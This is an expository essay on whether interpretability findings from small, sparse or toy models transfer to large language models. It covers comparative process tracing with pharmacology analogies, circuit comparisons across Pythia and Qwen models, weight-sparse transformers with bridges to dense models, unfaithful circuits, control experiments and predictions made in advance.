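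Steel proposes comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the steps of a process in an animal. Then they compare the animal with people only at the steps where a difference is likely and would change the result. They can often skip earlier steps, because checking a later step is enough if any earlier difference must show up there.

Aflatoxins, poisons made by moulds, cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. To find out which animal people resemble more, researchers compared how all three break the poisons down. The first phase was similar in all of them. In the second, mice made the poisons harmless very effectively, but rats and people did not. Aflatoxins also caused the same kind of mutation in living rats and in human cells grown in a laboratory. The researchers concluded, without giving anyone aflatoxin, that the rat was the better model for people.

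Two systems can share a mechanism and still respond differently to the same intervention. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* describes the trial of TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells. The part of the receptor it binds to is identical in monkeys and people. Six volunteers received one five-hundredth of the dose that had been harmless in monkeys, with catastrophic results. The likely reason is that a type of human immune cell has this receptor while the equivalent monkey cell lacks it. People shared the monkeys' mechanism but also had another one that responded to the drug.

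### Which steps of the toy network's addition should researchers compare?

Someone might claim that the language model GPT-J adds the way Nanda and colleagues' toy transformer does, by placing numbers on circles and multiplying their coordinates. Justifying that claim seems to require a full account of how GPT-J adds, which would make the toy network unnecessary.

Comparative process tracing would focus on the multiplication step, because Nikankin and colleagues found separate rules that suggest language models may do it differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this step in GPT-J, so their evidence justifies carrying over the circles but not yet the whole algorithm.

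The TGN1412 case suggests also checking for mechanisms that only the larger model has, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's path for estimating the size of a sum. Someone who knew only the toy network would wrongly predict the effect of disrupting the circles.

Unlike biologists, AI researchers can experiment freely on the system they want to understand, but they don't have time to examine everything in a large model. A toy network can therefore be useful even if researchers have to confirm its findings in the large model, because they can use it to decide which steps to examine there.

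### The same circuit in models of different sizes

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracks circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These models share a design and training text, so they differ mainly in size. The study uses four simple tasks, including the one in which John gives a drink to Mary.

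For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of a model's performance. To test a set, they replaced the signals on all other connections with signals from a sentence that calls for a different answer. They then worked out how the 160-million-parameter model chooses "Mary". Some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a final set copies "Mary" or lowers the score of "John".

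The researchers measured each step by disabling the heads responsible for it and dividing the effect by the effect of disabling every head that could have contributed. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, these shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that make the final choice. The heads responsible changed during training. One head in the 160-million-parameter model started copying names after 4 billion tokens and stopped at 30 billion, but others took over and the algorithm stayed the same. Larger models tended to use more parts, and most used a type of head that the 160-million-parameter model did not.

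This is good evidence that the mechanism isn't limited to one size. However, Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do, and warn that a harder task may have more possible solutions. They also studied only one family of models. The cholesterol drug compactin shows why that matters. It did almost nothing in rats but worked in dogs and monkeys, because rats compensate for the drug in a way that many other animals don't. Testing more rats would not have revealed the difference.

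*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares Pythia with Qwen2.5, a model family in which groups of attention heads share some weights. Venkatesh removed the most important heads one by one until a model's performance had fallen by 80%.

| Model | Heads removed: Mary and John | Heads removed: repeated random tokens | Heads removed: recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 2 | 22 | 50 |
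| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The model's family made much more difference than its size. Venkatesh thinks the shared weights are the reason, but acknowledges that the families also differ in their training data. The removals may not be comparable either. Each layer of the smaller Qwen model in the table has 12 heads that share two sets of weights, so removing one set can affect six heads. For facts, the crucial set was in the first layer, and removing it might damage the model in general. Testing the model on an unrelated task after the removal would show whether it did.

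*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) argues, based on models with about a billion parameters, that each frontier model would need its own circuit analysis, although models of the same class may share some broad regularities.

Even within one model, it is hard to tell whether two circuits are the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying repeated sequences across five Pythia models, using sequences of common tokens for some circuits and rare tokens for others. The circuits contained different connections but did the same job. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

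*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits for one version of a task often failed on another version. When two circuits each failed on the other's version, their most important connections still had a median overlap of 45%, only a little lower than the 54% for circuits that worked on both versions.

Counting shared connections is a poor way to decide whether two circuits use the same mechanism. Within one model, researchers can instead test each circuit on the other's inputs. Between models of different sizes, they have to compare what the circuits' parts do, as Tigges and colleagues did. The largest model in any of these circuit comparisons has about seven billion parameters. Frontier developers could make the same comparisons with their own models, but they have rarely published such work.

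### Linking a readable model to an ordinary one

Researchers can also train a model to be readable and link it to the model they want to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

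Researchers found the circuit for each task by freezing as many units as they could at their average values while keeping the model good at the task. Across 20 simple tasks, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models, whose weights are mostly non-zero, with the same overall loss. One circuit uses only nine connections to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One unit detects the opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

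These circuits explain only the sparse models. To study an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it and connected the two with bridges, one before each attention layer and each MLP layer. If *h* is the dense model's activations at some point and *z* the sparse model's, a bridge learns two translations:

*z* ≈ *f*(*E* · *h*) and *h* ≈ *D* · *z*,

where *E* and *D* are tables of weights and *f* keeps only the largest values. The researchers also ran inputs partly through one model and partly through the other, crossing at a bridge. They trained the sparse model so that the output of these mixed runs stayed close to the dense model's.

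They tested the bridges on a dense model with four layers. In the sparse model, they changed the unit for the type of quotation mark from double to single, then used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In another test, they made a line containing "return True" look internally like one containing "while True", which should end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to predict a colon, but the effect was weaker.

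These edits show that the dense model contains and uses the two features, but not that it computes them as the sparse model does. The same edits could work even if the dense model detected the type of mark in another way. Editing several successive steps would be a better test of the whole circuit.

Size is the main obstacle. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability. For frontier models, they suggest using bridges only for a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception. They also suggest building readable models up to the level of GPT-3, to learn which circuits to look for in larger ones.

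The circuit found in the readable, sparse model can also be wrong. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment and found that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but that some of those circuits did not work the way the full model does. In one task, the model reads a sentence such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" and has to choose the pronoun for the first person named, "him". Every sentence used to find the circuit had one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second person's gender.

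Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs found a circuit that did the task well enough. Drori then tried sentences in which both people had the same gender. The full model still gave the right pronoun about 81% of the time, but many of the circuits almost always gave the wrong one. In a different circuit, an attention head attended evenly to the whole sentence, although in the full model it attended strongly to the name.

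Drori blames the search for small circuits, not sparse training itself. Drori's version of the search set unneeded units to zero instead of their average values, which made the circuits smaller but perhaps less faithful, so Gao and colleagues' circuits may be more faithful. Testing Gao and colleagues' circuits on sentences unlike those used to find them would help settle whether they are.

### Testing methods on networks with known mechanisms

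Before a method is used on a large model, it should give the right answer on a network whose mechanism researchers already know. Tracr, a tool that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, translates short programs into transformer weights. The resulting networks are much tidier than trained ones, so InterpBench, a 2024 set of test networks, gets more realistic weights by training transformers to follow known circuits.

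*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* used a toy network with a known mechanism to test the kind of substitute that Ameisen and colleagues train for circuit tracing. The network computed logical functions in several steps, but the substitute could reproduce its answers by adding up one-step shortcuts. In a language model, this could make "Dallas" appear to lead directly to "Austin" even if the model computed "Texas" as an intermediate step. Researchers can guard against this by intervening on the original model, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced Texas with California.

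Neuroscientists can use simulated animals in the same way. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) used a simulated young zebrafish that swims in response to moving stripes. They knew every connection in its circuit. A language model wrote and repeatedly improved programs to predict the activity of 36 units in the circuit, using data from three patterns of movement. The researchers kept a fourth pattern for testing.

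On new data from the three familiar patterns, the best program's errors were almost ten times smaller than those of established forecasting methods. On the fourth pattern, its predictions were much worse. When the researchers compared the program with the real circuit, they found that the program relied on connections the circuit doesn't have. It had learned statistical shortcuts that worked only for the familiar patterns.

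They then repeated the search with information about how the circuit is organised, including which connections exist but not how strong they are. The best program now performed much better on the new pattern. It also recovered which connections excite and which inhibit, and their relative strengths. Its error in estimating the units' effects on one another was more than 30 times smaller than before.

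Bad predictions can also make a correct explanation look wrong. Even the true circuit predicted activity worse than a simple average when the researchers left out what the fish saw. An explanation of part of a language model could fail in the same way if it leaves out an important input.

The simulated fish is an unusually easy case because the researchers could observe every unit they wanted to predict. If a method fails on it, researchers have good reason to distrust that method's results on a large model. A method that succeeds might still fail on a larger network with many more mechanisms, and nobody knows a frontier model's mechanisms well enough to check the method against them directly.

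### Controls that should fail

If a method finds a convincing explanation where there is nothing to explain, its other explanations are also in doubt. Creamer and colleagues ran a control for this by shuffling the worm's connectome, but the walking fly had no such control.

Drori tried something similar with a nonsense task, in which the model should continue with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time. A circuit for choosing "he" or "she" with similar accuracy needed about ten units. Real tasks therefore produce smaller circuits, but a small circuit that works isn't enough to show that the model uses it. Drori also cites earlier studies in which similar searches found parts of random networks that performed well on vision tasks.

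In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues tried this kind of control on language models by training sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. An automated test rated the features about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. A random network can still respond differently to different words, so a feature that is active on one word may reflect the text rather than anything the network has learned. Features from trained models may still be meaningful, but a good interpretability score can't show that they are part of a learned computation.

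Random weights may also be too easy a control, since trained networks differ from random ones in many ways unrelated to a particular circuit. *A Path Already Walked* (2026), a position paper without experiments, recommends comparing a circuit's structure with that of altered networks that keep features such as layer order and the density of connections between layers. Any difference would then be harder to attribute to the network's general shape.

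Researchers who find no difference between two circuits need to show that their method can detect one when it exists. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a token from the prompt, and after the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from memory. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules used different parts of the model, and the circuit comparison detected the difference. This makes their finding that circuits for rare and common tokens do the same job more convincing, although the comparison could still have missed very small differences.

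The developer of a frontier model could use an untrained copy of it as a control with little extra compute, but published examples are rare.

### Predictions made in advance

A researcher who understands a mechanism should be able to predict what a model will do on inputs nobody has tried. Gao and colleagues did this with a sparse model that closes Python lists with one bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and another treats the list as nested if the average is high enough.

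If two of ten tokens are open brackets, the average is 0.2. If the list grows to 100 tokens with no more open brackets, the average falls to 0.02, even though the list is still nested. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would wrongly close a long nested list with a single bracket, and it did. They also made it close an ordinary list with two brackets by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before the list.

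Long lists also fooled dense models. This is the closest any of these studies came to using a circuit in one model to predict an unexpected mistake in another. However, the dense models were only about as capable as the sparse one, and they might struggle with long lists for a different reason. To find out, researchers could look for the averaged signal in a dense model and increase it on a long list. If the explanation is right, the model should go back to using two brackets.

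Researchers could test whether the toy network's circles carry over to a frontier model by changing the model's circles while it adds 36 and 59. They could set its positions on the circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 to those for 97, and leave its estimate of the sum's size alone. If the model combines these two kinds of information, it should answer 97 instead of 95. They should write down the prediction first and use numbers that played no part in finding the circles. The result would still apply only to the sums they tested, but it would be much harder to attribute to a lucky choice of examples. Researchers have often altered features in large models to check an explanation, but they have rarely used a small model to predict such a result in a frontier model.
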